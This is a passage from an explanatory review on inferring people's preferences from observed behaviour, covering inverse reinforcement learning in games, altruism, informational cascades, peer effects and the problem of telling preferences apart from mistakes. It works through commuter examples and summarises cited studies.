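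| Possible Lena | Tram's advantage when Milo is on the tram (x) | Tram's advantage when Milo is on the bus (y) | Tram share if Milo takes the tram on half of all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Milo's company | 0.50 | −0.39 | 57% |
| Doesn't mind either way | 0.28 | 0.28 | 80% |
| Avoids Milo | −0.50 | 2.61 | over 99% |

All three take the tram on 80 percent of days if Milo takes it on 75 percent. Freihaut and Ramponi show that this holds in general. With quantal response, the learner can recover the average payoff of each action, given how the other players behave, but not the payoff of each combination of actions.

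One way to choose among the three is to assume that Lena's payoff is the sum of a part that depends only on her own choice and a part that depends only on Milo's. Then x and y must be equal, which leaves only the second row. Freihaut and Ramponi use this kind of assumption, together with the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss, to recover rewards up to a constant. In Lena's case, though, it would fix in advance what the learner is supposed to infer.

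It's better to see Lena respond to something new. If Milo's employer changed his hours and he started taking the tram on only half of all days, the three Lenas would behave very differently, as the last column of the table shows. The change has to affect Milo without changing what Lena wants, so a new tram timetable wouldn't work.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when one pattern of behavior is enough to determine the payoffs in a two-player zero-sum game. It assumes that payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with weights the learner has to find. If the players have m and n actions, quantal response gives m + n − 2 equations. The learner can determine the weights if and only if there are as many independent equations as weights.

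A fare dodger and an inspector who each choose between two tram lines fit this description. Their choices give two equations with, say, two unknown weights: how much the dodger minds being caught, and how much they dislike line B. Suppose the dodger rides line A on 60 percent of days, the inspector checks it on 70 percent, and the noise level is 1 euro. The inspector's choices depend only on the first weight, which is ln(70/30) / (0.6 − 0.4) ≈ 4.2 euros. The dodger's choices then give about 2.1 euros for the second. But if both divide their days evenly between the lines, the first weight drops out of both equations. The learner can then tell that the dodger doesn't mind which line they take, but not how much they mind being caught.

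When the condition holds, the error in the payoffs shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves the error. Otherwise, Liao and colleagues construct a set that, with high probability, contains all the payoffs that fit. This set converges to the true feasible set at the same rate.

The learner can also create variation on purpose. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it with some noise. They seek an estimate of the follower's reward that is good enough for choosing a policy, rather than the exact reward. Even this can be impossible if the leader sees responses to only one policy. In some games, the leader then risks choosing a policy that falls short of the best by at least a fixed amount, however many responses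 it has seen.

Their algorithm instead chooses each new policy by how much the leader is likely to learn from the response. The resulting loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, nearly the best possible rate. In a simulated wildlife park where rangers had to infer what poachers wanted, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative tested, including some that could observe how poachers responded to equilibrium patrols. A transport office could do something similar by varying its ticket inspections for a few months.

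Quantal response gives a game a single equilibrium when one player's gain is the other's loss, or when choices are noisy enough, but not in general. Many methods for games use it because it is supposed to give every game a single equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi recommend it for this reason. In the game where Lena and Milo like company, especially on the tram, a noise level of 0.20 allows one equilibrium in which both take the tram on more than 99 percent of days and another in which both take the bus on more than 99 percent of days. The equations that link payoffs to observed choices still hold, but a learner that uses the payoffs to predict the effect of a new policy must also work out which equilibrium people will reach.

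The problem also grows quickly with the size of the group. If 20 commuters each choose between tram and bus, there are about a million combinations, and each commuter could have a different payoff for each one. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the data needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations. For a whole city, the learner needs a simplifying assumption, such as that people care how many others are on the tram but not who they are.

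### Separating altruism from self-interest

People may also care about what happens to others. Suppose Nora and Otto commute from the same station. Nora arrives first and can take the last parking space or leave it for Otto and park farther away. The learner estimates from how often she leaves it that parking farther away is worth 1 euro to her. She may enjoy the walk, or she may dislike it but want Otto to have the space.

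Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this by giving each person an intrinsic reward, r, and a level of altruism, λ. In a group of n people, person i acts to maximize

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ × (average intrinsic reward of the other n − 1 people)

Someone with λ = 0 is purely selfish. With λ = 1, they care as much about the others' average reward as about their own, and with a negative λ, they are willing to give up some of their own reward to make others worse off.

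If the space is worth 4 euros to Otto, then Nora's intrinsic reward for parking farther away plus 4λ must equal 1. An intrinsic reward of 1 with no altruism fits, and so does an intrinsic reward of −1 with λ = 0.5. No amount of data on Nora and Otto alone can distinguish the two. But on some days Nora commutes with Pia, who would gain only 1 euro from the space, and Nora's choices on those days imply that parking farther away is worth −0.50 to her. Reducing the other person's gain by 3 euros lowers the value to Nora by 1.50, so λ is 0.5 and her intrinsic reward is −1, which means she dislikes the walk.

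The learner also has to infer what the space is worth to Otto and Pia from their behavior, which mixes self-interest and altruism, so it needs to observe them in more than one group too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each person in two groups is sufficient to determine everyone's altruism exactly and their intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if the groups behave differently enough. For groups of n people, one extra person and three groups can suffice. With pairs, the three groups are Nora with Otto, Otto with Pia, and Nora with Pia.

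"Differently enough" is a condition on the rank of a matrix. To build the matrix, the learner records, for each of Nora's possible actions, how likely each situation is to lead to each of the others, given how her companions behave, and then combines the tables for the two groups. If there are S possible situations, the matrix must have rank 2S − 1, one less than the maximum. If the rank is lower, some of the ambiguity from potentials remains, as it did for the commuter who swapped a parking permit for a tram pass.

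The proof assumes that people are in a quantal response equilibrium, but the researchers' preferred method doesn't. That method first estimates how each group behaves, then favors rewards and altruism levels under which everyone's behavior is close to a good response to everyone else's.

They tested the method on randomly generated three-player games with 512 situations and four simulated agents. Errors were scaled so that random guessing has an error of 1. With data from all four possible groups, the error in the estimated altruism was 0.024. With the same amount of data from a single group, it was 0.352, and the error in the intrinsic rewards was about seven times as large. Another of their methods, which does assume quantal response, had an error of only 0.059 with a single group, but it was unreliable in games with four players.

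In a second test, three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen. One got a reward for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both. All were selfish or slightly spiteful, so they sometimes got in each other's way. The researchers inferred what each chef wanted, then replaced one of them with an AI partner whose altruism they could set to any level. With data from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost exactly as it would have if it had known the chefs' true rewards. An existing method, which learned from a single pair, did much worse. Making that method's partner more altruistic didn't help the remaining chef and sometimes did harm, because the partner promoted things the chef didn't want.

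The approach's assumptions are hard to meet in a city. People must know what their companions want, which is plausible for colleagues but not for strangers on a tram. They must also care equally about everyone. If Otto is Nora's brother and she cares about him but not about Pia, the learner will wrongly attribute part of this difference to a stronger dislike of walking.

### Inferring the rules of the game

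Sometimes people's goals are fairly clear but the rules are unknown. Delivery-app couriers want to earn money, but the company may not disclose how bonuses depend on where all the couriers go. In *DIML*, An and Du (2026) try to recover such a rule, which they call a mechanism, from behavior alone. A mechanism takes everyone's actions and returns a payoff for each person.

Their method starts with a neural network that represents a guess at the mechanism. At each step, it calculates what each courier would have earned from every possible action, given what the others did. A simulated courier keeps a running score for each action based on these earnings and usually picks an action with a high score. The method then adjusts the network to make the couriers' real choices as likely as possible.

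The method works better with data from people who are still learning. If Lena's choices depend on what Milo has done recently, the method can compare her choices after a run of tram days and after a run of bus days. It can then estimate x and y separately, which it couldn't do from a settled pattern.

An and Du tested their method only on simulated agents, in groups of three or four for most mechanisms and up to 300 for a simpler kind in which only the number of agents taking each action matters. It recovered differences in payoffs well, including for congestion tolls and subsidies for public goods, although a method given the form of the toll or subsidy in advance did better. Nobody knows the right settings for how real couriers learn, and when An and Du gave their method the wrong settings for the simulated agents, its errors grew and its predictions for agents who learn differently became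 poor.

### Harms that people can't respond to

An and Du prove that, even in the best case, the learner recovers only the differences between the payoffs of a person's own actions, holding everyone else's actions fixed. For each combination of the others' actions, adding the same amount to all of that person's payoffs doesn't change the predicted behavior. The learner can't recover this amount, which may be what matters most for the mayor.

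Jana and Karl, the neighbors who each gain 1 by driving although both would prefer a street without cars, show why. Here are Jana's payoffs in that game and in another that fits their behavior equally well:

| Outcome | Jana's payoff in the original game | Jana's payoff in the other game |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the tram | 3 | 3 |
| Only Jana drives | 4 | 4 |
| Only Karl drives | 1 | 3 |
| Both drive | 2 | 4 |

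The second game adds 2 to Jana's payoff whenever Karl drives, which removes the harm his car does to her, and changes Karl's payoffs in the same way. In both games, Jana gains 1 by driving, whether or not Karl drives. As long as Jana and Karl care only about their own payoffs, the two games are consistent with the same behavior under exact equilibrium, quantal response and low regret. But if the city closes the street to cars, each person's payoff rises from 2 to 3 in the original game and falls from 4 to 3 in the second.

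Jana can't do anything about Karl's car by choosing how she travels, so her travel choices don't show how much it bothers her. If the harm is a delay, the learner can assume that she minds losing a minute equally whoever causes it, and estimate how much she minds from her own choice of route. For noise or danger, it needs data on choices between streets, such as whether people pay more for similar homes where there is less traffic.

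## Separating preferences from imitation

The methods so far mostly assume that people know what their options are worth to them. People who don't know often look at what others have chosen, so a large crowd's behavior can reflect the opinions of very few of its members.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone initially thinks there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each of 100 people then gets a private, equally reliable tip. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels out what the first person's choice revealed, so she relies on the initial odds and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people eat at A, although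 their tips together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently studied the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In an informational cascade, it makes sense for each person to ignore their own information and follow the people who acted before them.

### How often the crowd is wrong

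Suppose a new tram line and a new bus line open on the same day. One is faster for everybody, but nobody knows which. Each commuter has a private impression that is right 60 percent of the time. They choose one at a time, after seeing all earlier choices, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced.

Suppose the tram is the faster line, and each commuter's impression favors it with probability 0.6. The first commuter follows their own impression. The second makes the same choice if their impressions agree and tosses a coin if they don't. So the second commuter takes the tram with probability 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.8 if the first took the tram, and takes the bus with probability 0.4 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.7 if the first took the bus.

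| First two commuters | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both take the tram | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Both take the bus | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| One takes each | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

If the first two agree, the third commuter joins them regardless of their own impression, and so does everyone after that. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the third commuter starts afresh. The crowd therefore settles on the slower line with probability

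0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48) ≈ 0.37

A larger crowd doesn't help, because the chance that no cascade has started after ten commuters is 0.24⁵, or about 0.08 percent. Even if each impression were right 80 percent of the time, the crowd would settle on the slower line about one time in seven.

The crowd would be right much more often if commuters could see one another's impressions instead of just their choices. The majority of 25 impressions is right about 85 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98 percent. In a cascade, the crowd is right 63 percent of the time, which is barely better than one commuter alone.

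Suppose a thousand people take the bus, and all of them want the faster line. Everyone after the first two would have taken the bus whatever they thought of it, so the thousand choices contain about as much evidence as the first two. A learner that sees all thousand on the bus might still infer a strong preference for buses.

Cascades are also easy to break. If the first two commuters took the tram, a third whose own impression favors the bus still thinks the tram is faster, but is only 53 percent sure. One published travel time could be enough to make such people act on their own impressions again.

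A learner can look for choices that people made before they could see anyone else's. Banerjee notes that a group might agree in advance to keep its first few members from observing one another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reports that judges in the ancient Jewish high court voted from most junior to most senior, which stopped the junior judges from deferring to the senior ones. The review also explains that cascades depend on coarse choices. When people choose an amount, such as how many tickets to buy in advance, their decisions usually still vary with their private information.

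### Eight histories of the same market

A city has only one history, so it's hard to know whether its most popular option could easily have lost. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran several histories side by side. They built a website where 14,341 people, most recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

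A fifth of the participants, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero. The researchers ran two experiments, each with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. In the first, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, each world listed its songs from most to least downloaded, which made popularity more visible but also put popular songs where people look first.

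In both experiments, downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Songs that did well in the independent group seldom did badly in the worlds, and its least popular songs seldom became big hits there, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later cited "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

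Salganik and colleagues conclude that under social influence, "markets do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". Someone who saw only one world could easily mistake its hits for a record of what people like.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then inverted the displayed popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually regained their popularity.

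These participants had little at stake. Half of them listened to at most one song, and the downloads were free. Commuters who take a slow bus every day have more reason to try something else, and they learn from their own experience as well as from others. Chance differences in early popularity probably matter less for such choices than for songs, films or the first week of a new bus line.

### The reflection problem

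Outside an experiment, the learner usually has no independent group for comparison. Suppose employees at one workplace take an average of 12 bus trips a month and employees at another take 6. The first group may like buses more, or its members may copy one another more. A simple linear model allows for both:

a person's trips = own inclination + J × average trips at the workplace

Here J measures peer influence. If we average both sides over a workplace, we get

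average trips = average inclination / (1 − J)

| Peer influence (J) | Average inclination, first workplace | Average inclination, second workplace | Extra trips per person if a discount raises everyone's inclination by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |

Every row fits the averages perfectly, as does any other value of J between 0 and 1. But the rows imply different tastes and different-sized effects from a discount.

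Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993. He compared it to watching a person and their mirror image move at the same time, without knowing whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

Records on individuals help less than one might hope. Suppose the learner also knows how far each employee lives from a bus stop. Manski's linear model then has four unknowns, k, J, c and d:

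trips = k + J × (average trips) + c × (own distance) + d × (average distance)

The last term covers effects that colleagues have without anyone copying them. For example, an employer may build a larger car park if most of its staff live far from a bus stop. Averaging over the workplace and substituting the result back gives

trips = k / (1 − J) + c × (own distance) + [(Jc + d) / (1 − J)] × (average distance)

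The records determine only three numbers: a constant and the effects of the two distances. Suppose each kilometer of an employee's own distance reduces their trips by 2, and each kilometer of average distance reduces them by another 2. These effects fit both J = 0.5 with d = 0 and J = 0 with d = −2. Persuading a few people to take the bus would lead others to take it too in the first case, but not in the second.

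Colleagues may also share something the learner hasn't recorded, such as a bus stop outside the office. And people tend to choose friends who resemble them, so friends may behave alike without influencing each other.

### Dan, Bob and the BBC

A learner can sometimes separate taste from influence if the available options change. Chambers, Cuhadaroglu and Masatlioglu (2019), in *Behavioral Influence*, model two people who influence each other. The probability that Dan chooses option x is

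[w(x) + α × (probability that Bob chooses x)] / (the sum of the same expression over all available options)

The weight w(x) is the probability that Dan would choose x if he were alone and had every option available. These weights add up to 1. The parameter α, which can't be negative, measures how much Bob's choices influence Dan's. Bob has his own weights and α. If α is 0, Dan chooses in proportion to his own weights, as in a standard model by the psychologist Duncan Luce.

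In the paper's example, Dan and Bob read the BBC and the Daily Mail, and then a third news source, the Conversation, launches.

| News source | Dan, two sources | Dan, three sources | Dan's own weight | Bob, two sources | Bob, three sources | Bob's own weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 71% | 60% | 0.10 | 78% | 70% | 0.80 |
| Conversation | n/a | 14% | 0.30 | n/a | 11% | 0.08 |
| Daily Mail | 29% | 26% | 0.60 | 22% | 19% | 0.12 |

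Dan would read the BBC least if he were alone. With two sources, he seems to prefer it by a wide margin, but his α is 5 and Bob's is 1.

With three sources, Dan's reading is one part his own taste and five parts Bob's behavior. For the BBC, this gives (0.10 + 5 × 0.70) / 6 = 0.60. But we can't tell from these figures alone that α is 5, because Dan would read the same things if he ignored Bob and his own weights were 0.60, 0.14 and 0.26.

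Comparing the two periods separates these possibilities, because the launch changes Dan's ratio of BBC to Daily Mail reading if α is 5 but not if he ignored Bob. In that first case, Dan's weights for the two sources available before the launch add up to 0.7, so his own taste counts for 0.7 parts in 5.7. Afterward it counts for 1 part in 6. The new source therefore moves him slightly away from Bob, and the ratio falls from 2.39 to 2.33.

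Such a small change is hard to measure. Putting the table's rounded percentages into the paper's formulas gives Dan a negative α, which the model doesn't allow. Measuring one of his shares to within about a tenth of a percentage point would take roughly 200,000 visits, and even that precision might not be enough.

The ratio could also fall for a reason unrelated to Bob. If the Conversation resembles the BBC more than it resembles the Daily Mail, it will take a larger proportion of Dan's BBC time than of his Daily Mail time. Luce's model rules this out by assumption. If the learner saw more changes to the list of sources, it could test the whole model, because its estimate of α should be the same whichever source is missing.

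If Dan and Bob always behaved identically, even perfect data wouldn't reveal how much they influence each other. Dan might share Bob's tastes, or he might simply copy Bob. Chambers and colleagues exclude this case for that reason. Nearly identical behavior is almost as bad, because the formula for Dan's own weight is

w(x) = Dan's share + α × (Dan's share − Bob's share)

when all the sources are available. If α is 20, a difference of one percentage point in their reading changes the inferred weight by 20 points.

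The method extends to larger groups, where it can also identify who influences whom, as long as nobody's behavior is just an average of other people's. That condition becomes harder to meet as the group grows, unless there are many options and the learner sees people choose from many different lists.

### Other ways to detect influence

Gaps in a social network can also help. Suppose Rosa copies Sam and Sam copies Tess, but Rosa and Tess have never met. If a new bus stop opens on Tess's street and Rosa starts taking the bus more often, the effect must have reached her through Sam. Yann Bramoullé, Habiba Djebbari and Bernard Fortin showed in 2009 that such gaps usually solve the reflection problem in linear models. This works only if the learner knows the network and the new stop isn't useful to Rosa herself.

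The learner can also use the order of events. *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* (Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao, 2019, revised June 2026) assumes that people reconsider their choices at random moments and never two at once. If Sam switches to the bus on Monday and Rosa reconsiders on Tuesday, his switch may have affected her choice, but her choice can't have affected his switch. With a long enough record, the learner can compare what Rosa does after others have made different choices, and identify her peers as the people whose switches change what she does.

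Kashaev and colleagues also separate peers' influence on which options a person considers from their influence on how much she likes those options. Suppose Rosa thinks of taking the bus on 40 percent of days when no colleague takes it and on 80 percent of days when Sam does. Whenever she thinks of it, she takes it half the time. Sam then doubles her bus trips, from 20 to 40 percent of days, without making her like the bus more. In the model, the chance that she thinks of the bus depends only on how many of her peers take it, while her liking for it can also depend on how many take the tram. This difference lets the learner work out which kind of influence Sam has. If he affects only her attention, her choices among the options she considers still reflect her own preferences.

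They applied the method to two Chinese tea chains deciding where to open stores. They found that the firms considered only some of the available markets and that ignoring this would distort estimates of how profitable those markets were.

People may also pay attention to only some of their peers, perhaps those who already choose as they do. Kashaev and Lazzati (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection*, show that this selective attention can make people with similar tastes behave even more alike. To estimate who pays attention to whom, they compare similar people who have different numbers of potential peers. In their data, five fast-food chains in China often overlooked some competitors and opened too many restaurants as a result.

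Both methods need long records of repeated choices, and they assume that tastes stay the same throughout. If a fare cut leads Sam to start taking the bus on Monday and Rosa on Tuesday, a learner without fare data will wrongly attribute Rosa's switch to Sam's influence.

Ye (2026), in *Aspiration-Weighted Influence*, needs neither a long record nor a change in the options. The paper studies influence in one direction, such as from a celebrity to a follower. When both have the same options, the follower's choices are a weighted average:

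follower's share = (1 − α) × own taste + α × share in what the follower sees

Suppose Uma follows a travel blogger. In a month when the blogger takes the tram for 80 percent of trips and the bus for the rest, Uma takes the tram 52 percent of the time. In a month when the blogger's tram share is 30 percent, Uma's is 37 percent. Her tram share fell by 15 points when the blogger's fell by 50, so α = 0.3. Her own taste for the tram is then (0.52 − 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.7 = 0.40. Uma would take the bus more often than the tram if she weren't imitating the blogger, although she mostly took the tram in the first month.

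The model also covers options that Uma can't afford. If half the blogger's trips were by helicopter and the rest still split 80 to 20 between tram and bus, Uma's tram share would fall from 52 to about 47 percent, closer to her own taste. In both cases, the method works only if the blogger's trips change for reasons unrelated to Uma.

Researchers can measure people's preferences before showing them what others chose. Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024), in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences*, had 174 students choose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to factual questions. For the last 10 of 60 decisions in each task, the students saw what five others had chosen. The researchers predicted how strongly a student would prefer painting A to painting B from how that student had compared each of them with paintings C and D. They didn't ask anyone the same question twice,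 because people might then repeat their first answer to be consistent.

The students followed others in both tasks, but more strongly on factual questions. A student who thought twice as many people chose A as B had estimated odds of choosing A about 6 times as high for questions, and 2.3 times as high for paintings, as a student who thought opinion was evenly divided. The figure for paintings is quite uncertain. Dvorak and Fischbacher add that, from average behavior alone, it would have been virtually impossible to infer how people respond to others.

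They also simulated the students continuing to choose and observe one another for 100 rounds. The majority usually ended up with the option that the group preferred on average. This result is more hopeful for a learner than the cascade model's, but the simulated students already had their own tastes, while the commuters knew very little about the new lines.

### Conformity that hides disagreement

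People sometimes follow others in public while privately wanting something else. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies* he argues that it can keep widely disliked customs and governments in place for decades.

Suppose ten managers would all rather take the tram than drive, but each worries that taking it would look bad. The first will switch whatever the others do, the second will switch once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on. All ten end up taking the tram. Now suppose the first manager won't switch until one other person has. Then nobody switches, and all ten keep driving. They prefer the tram in both cases, so the learner can't infer their preferences from seeing them all drive. Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

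Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their review that conformity from fear of sanctions is usually more stable than conformity from a cascade. A small shock can overturn sanction-based conformity only if people are close to a tipping point, as these managers are.

In an experiment published in 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott measured hidden disagreement in Saudi Arabia. They brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30, and asked them anonymously whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Eighty-seven percent said yes, but about three quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

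The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. Afterward, all the men could choose between a gift card and signing up their wives for a job-matching service. Of the men told the true figure, 32 percent chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, about 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 percent of the other men's wives.

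A learner that inferred these men's views from how few of their wives worked would have concluded the opposite of what the men believed. The experiment provides less evidence about what the women wanted, because the researchers asked the men.

### When people want to follow others

Following others may be part of what people value, although imitation has so far looked like a distortion that the learner should remove. Someone may listen to a song because their friends know it, or use a messaging app because everyone they want to message is on it. In such cases, removing peer influence would remove a real preference.

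Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch listed several explanations of conformity older than their own, including sanctions, practical benefits from doing the same thing, and a taste for conformity itself. These explanations differ in what they imply about people's values and in what changes would stop people from following the crowd.

| Why people follow the crowd | What would stop them | What the learner can infer |
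|---|---|---|
| They think others know something | Better information about the options | They want a good result, but not necessarily this option |
| They fear disapproval | Choosing in private, or learning that others secretly agree | They want to avoid the penalty, and may dislike the option |
| They benefit from making the same choice | Getting the same benefit without matching, for example if messaging apps could exchange messages | They want to coordinate, perhaps on a different option |
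| They enjoy fitting in | Caring less about the people they follow | They value the conformity itself |

Dvorak and Fischbacher's experiment provides some evidence on the first two explanations. When an outsider saw the choices of six students and picked one of them to lose 10 euros, the students conformed more in their choice of paintings, but their conformity on factual questions did not change. When the outsider instead picked a student to receive 10 euros, the students conformed less on paintings. Conformity about paintings therefore seems to depend partly on how people expect others to treat them, while conformity on factual questions looks more like an attempt to get the answer right.

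The Saudi experiment is harder to classify. Men who learned that others agreed with them may have become less afraid of disapproval. But they may also have taken the others' opinions as evidence that a job would be good for their families.

When people benefit from making the same choice or enjoy fitting in, the learner should infer what each person wants given what others do. Everyone on a messaging app might prefer to switch to another app together, even though nobody wants to switch alone. Chambers and colleagues' weights describe what Dan would read if he were alone, but that may not matter much to him if he reads the news mainly to talk about it with Bob.

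## Separating preferences from mistakes

People who pay no attention to others can still choose badly. For example, a driver might take the ring road without knowing that the new tram is faster. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect the effects of beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. To avoid this, the learner needs a way to identify mistaken choices.

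### Three explanations of one commuter

Vera drives to work every day. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward into actions, biases included. At least three such pairs fit Vera:

| Vera's reward | Vera's planner | What would help her |
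|---|---|---|
| Driving 1, tram 0 | Always picks the best option | Easier driving |
| Driving −1, tram 0 | Always picks the worst option | Anything that stops her driving |
| Everything 0 | Drives whatever the reward is | Nothing, because she wants nothing |

More data on Vera's behavior, even with new roads and fares, won't show whether she loves driving or hates it and always chooses wrongly, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves her predicted behavior the same in every situation. The ambiguity from potential terms is milder, because a learner can resolve it by watching an error-free person in enough different environments.

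Most people would dismiss the last two rows as silly, and a natural way to justify this is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Every explanation has to reproduce Vera's behavior, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behavior.
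2. The silly explanations need only a few more lines. One is "do this, whatever the reward", and another is "give a reward of 1 for whatever she does".
3. Any sensible explanation becomes its opposite if we add two minus signs, which takes almost no extra code.
4. A sensible explanation needs a lot of extra detail, such as how strong each of Vera's biases is and when it affects her.

The first three steps hold for any programming language in which these operations are short. The last is a conjecture supported by examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers can change what people are willing to pay, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include such differences. If the conjecture is right, favoring simpler explanations would lead us to choose the silly ones over the sensible one. Even if it's wrong, we can't use simplicity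 to tell what Vera wants from the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how well they pursue it, which it can't get from observation alone. They note that people often agree about one another's mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. But the agreement has limits, since Americans and Indians in a 1984 study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways.

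### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Learners can do fairly well by assuming that people are roughly competent. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grid maps, including some who were shortsighted or overconfident. They trained a neural network to learn how each kind of person plans, on the assumption that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The network started out as a nearly perfect planner and then adjusted to fit the person's behavior. The researchers scored each method by how much of the maximum reward someone would collect by planning with the inferred reward:

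| What the method assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is close to optimal, with biases to learn | 86% |
| The same, but without the nearly perfect starting point | 3% |
| The person makes no mistakes | 67% |
| The person makes only random mistakes | 80% |

Another version, which was given the true rewards for some tasks, scored about 90 percent. A city could similarly look at people traveling to an exam, who almost certainly want to arrive on time. Their late arrivals suggest how much people underestimate travel times.

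The network itself was imprecise. When the simulated person made no mistakes, an exact planner scored 98 percent, while the learned planners scored about 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. It is also a strong assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since someone might misjudge travel times but never parking costs.

Some mistakes disappear with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies people who are still finding out what works for them. If an observer assumes only that these people's average regret shrinks toward zero, it can infer the best option by guessing that they want whatever they did last, but it can't infer how much better that option is. A commuter who tries everything and settles on the tram looks the same whether the tram is worth 50 cents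 more to them or 5 euros. If people instead end up choosing with a known amount of random error, how often they choose each option also reveals how much better one is than another.

Other mistakes persist. Suppose Wim's tram is on time on 80 percent of days, but he remembers a quarter of the on-time days as late. He thinks it is on time on only 60 percent of days, so he chooses exactly like an unbiased commuter whose tram really is on time that often. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that an observer who sees only the choices can't tell two such people apart, however long the record. A city could detect Wim's bias if it also had punctuality records, though it would have more trouble with biases about comfort or safety.

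Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect some biases by intervening. If the observer makes an option fail enough times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it, but someone who discounts bad news about options they already believe in won't. A transport office is unlikely to delay trams on purpose, but a month of frequent breakdowns might provide similar evidence. This test wouldn't work on Wim, because he notices every late tram and forgets only some of the punctual ones.

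### Games in which errors can explain anything

Lena took the tram on 80 percent of days. From this, a learner that assumed quantal response estimated that the tram was worth about 0.28 euros more to her than the bus. That estimate depends heavily on what kind of errors she makes.

Suppose that, given what Milo does, the tram is worth 1 euro more to Lena than the bus, but she takes the bus on 90 percent of days. Quantal response can explain this too if she overestimates the bus's value by 1.50 euros on those days, underestimates it by 13.50 euros on the other 10 percent, and always values the tram correctly. Her errors average to zero, because 0.9 × 1.50 = 0.1 × 13.50. Every day she chooses the option that looks better to her, but she usually ends up with the worse one.

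Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that with suitable errors, quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of play in any game, as long as people use every action at least occasionally. This holds even if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they must all follow the same distribution. To rule out any patterns, a researcher needs stronger restrictions, such as imposing both of these at once, as the standard version does. Without such restrictions, a good fit is no evidence for quantal response, and a learner that doesn't know the payoffs can't infer anything about them from one pattern of play.

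A learner can also go wrong by holding the error model fixed and fitting the payoffs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a standard form of IRL can find a reward for any behavior that gives every action some probability. That reward is well defined, but it may not be the one the person has.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, responded to an early draft of the proof. They agreed that errors need restrictions and proposed restricting people's responses directly. People must choose better options more often than worse ones, and must choose an option more often when its payoff rises and the others stay the same. This rules out Lena's strange errors. If she takes the tram on 80 percent of days, the learner can then conclude that she prefers it, but not by how much.

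Haile and colleagues think the most promising tests compare behavior across games, on the assumption that the errors stay the same. If the city cuts the tram fare and Milo's behavior doesn't change, Lena should take the tram at least as often as before. Likewise, if the city closes a bike path that she sometimes uses, she shouldn't become less likely to take the tram. The assumption could fail if people think harder when more money is at stake.

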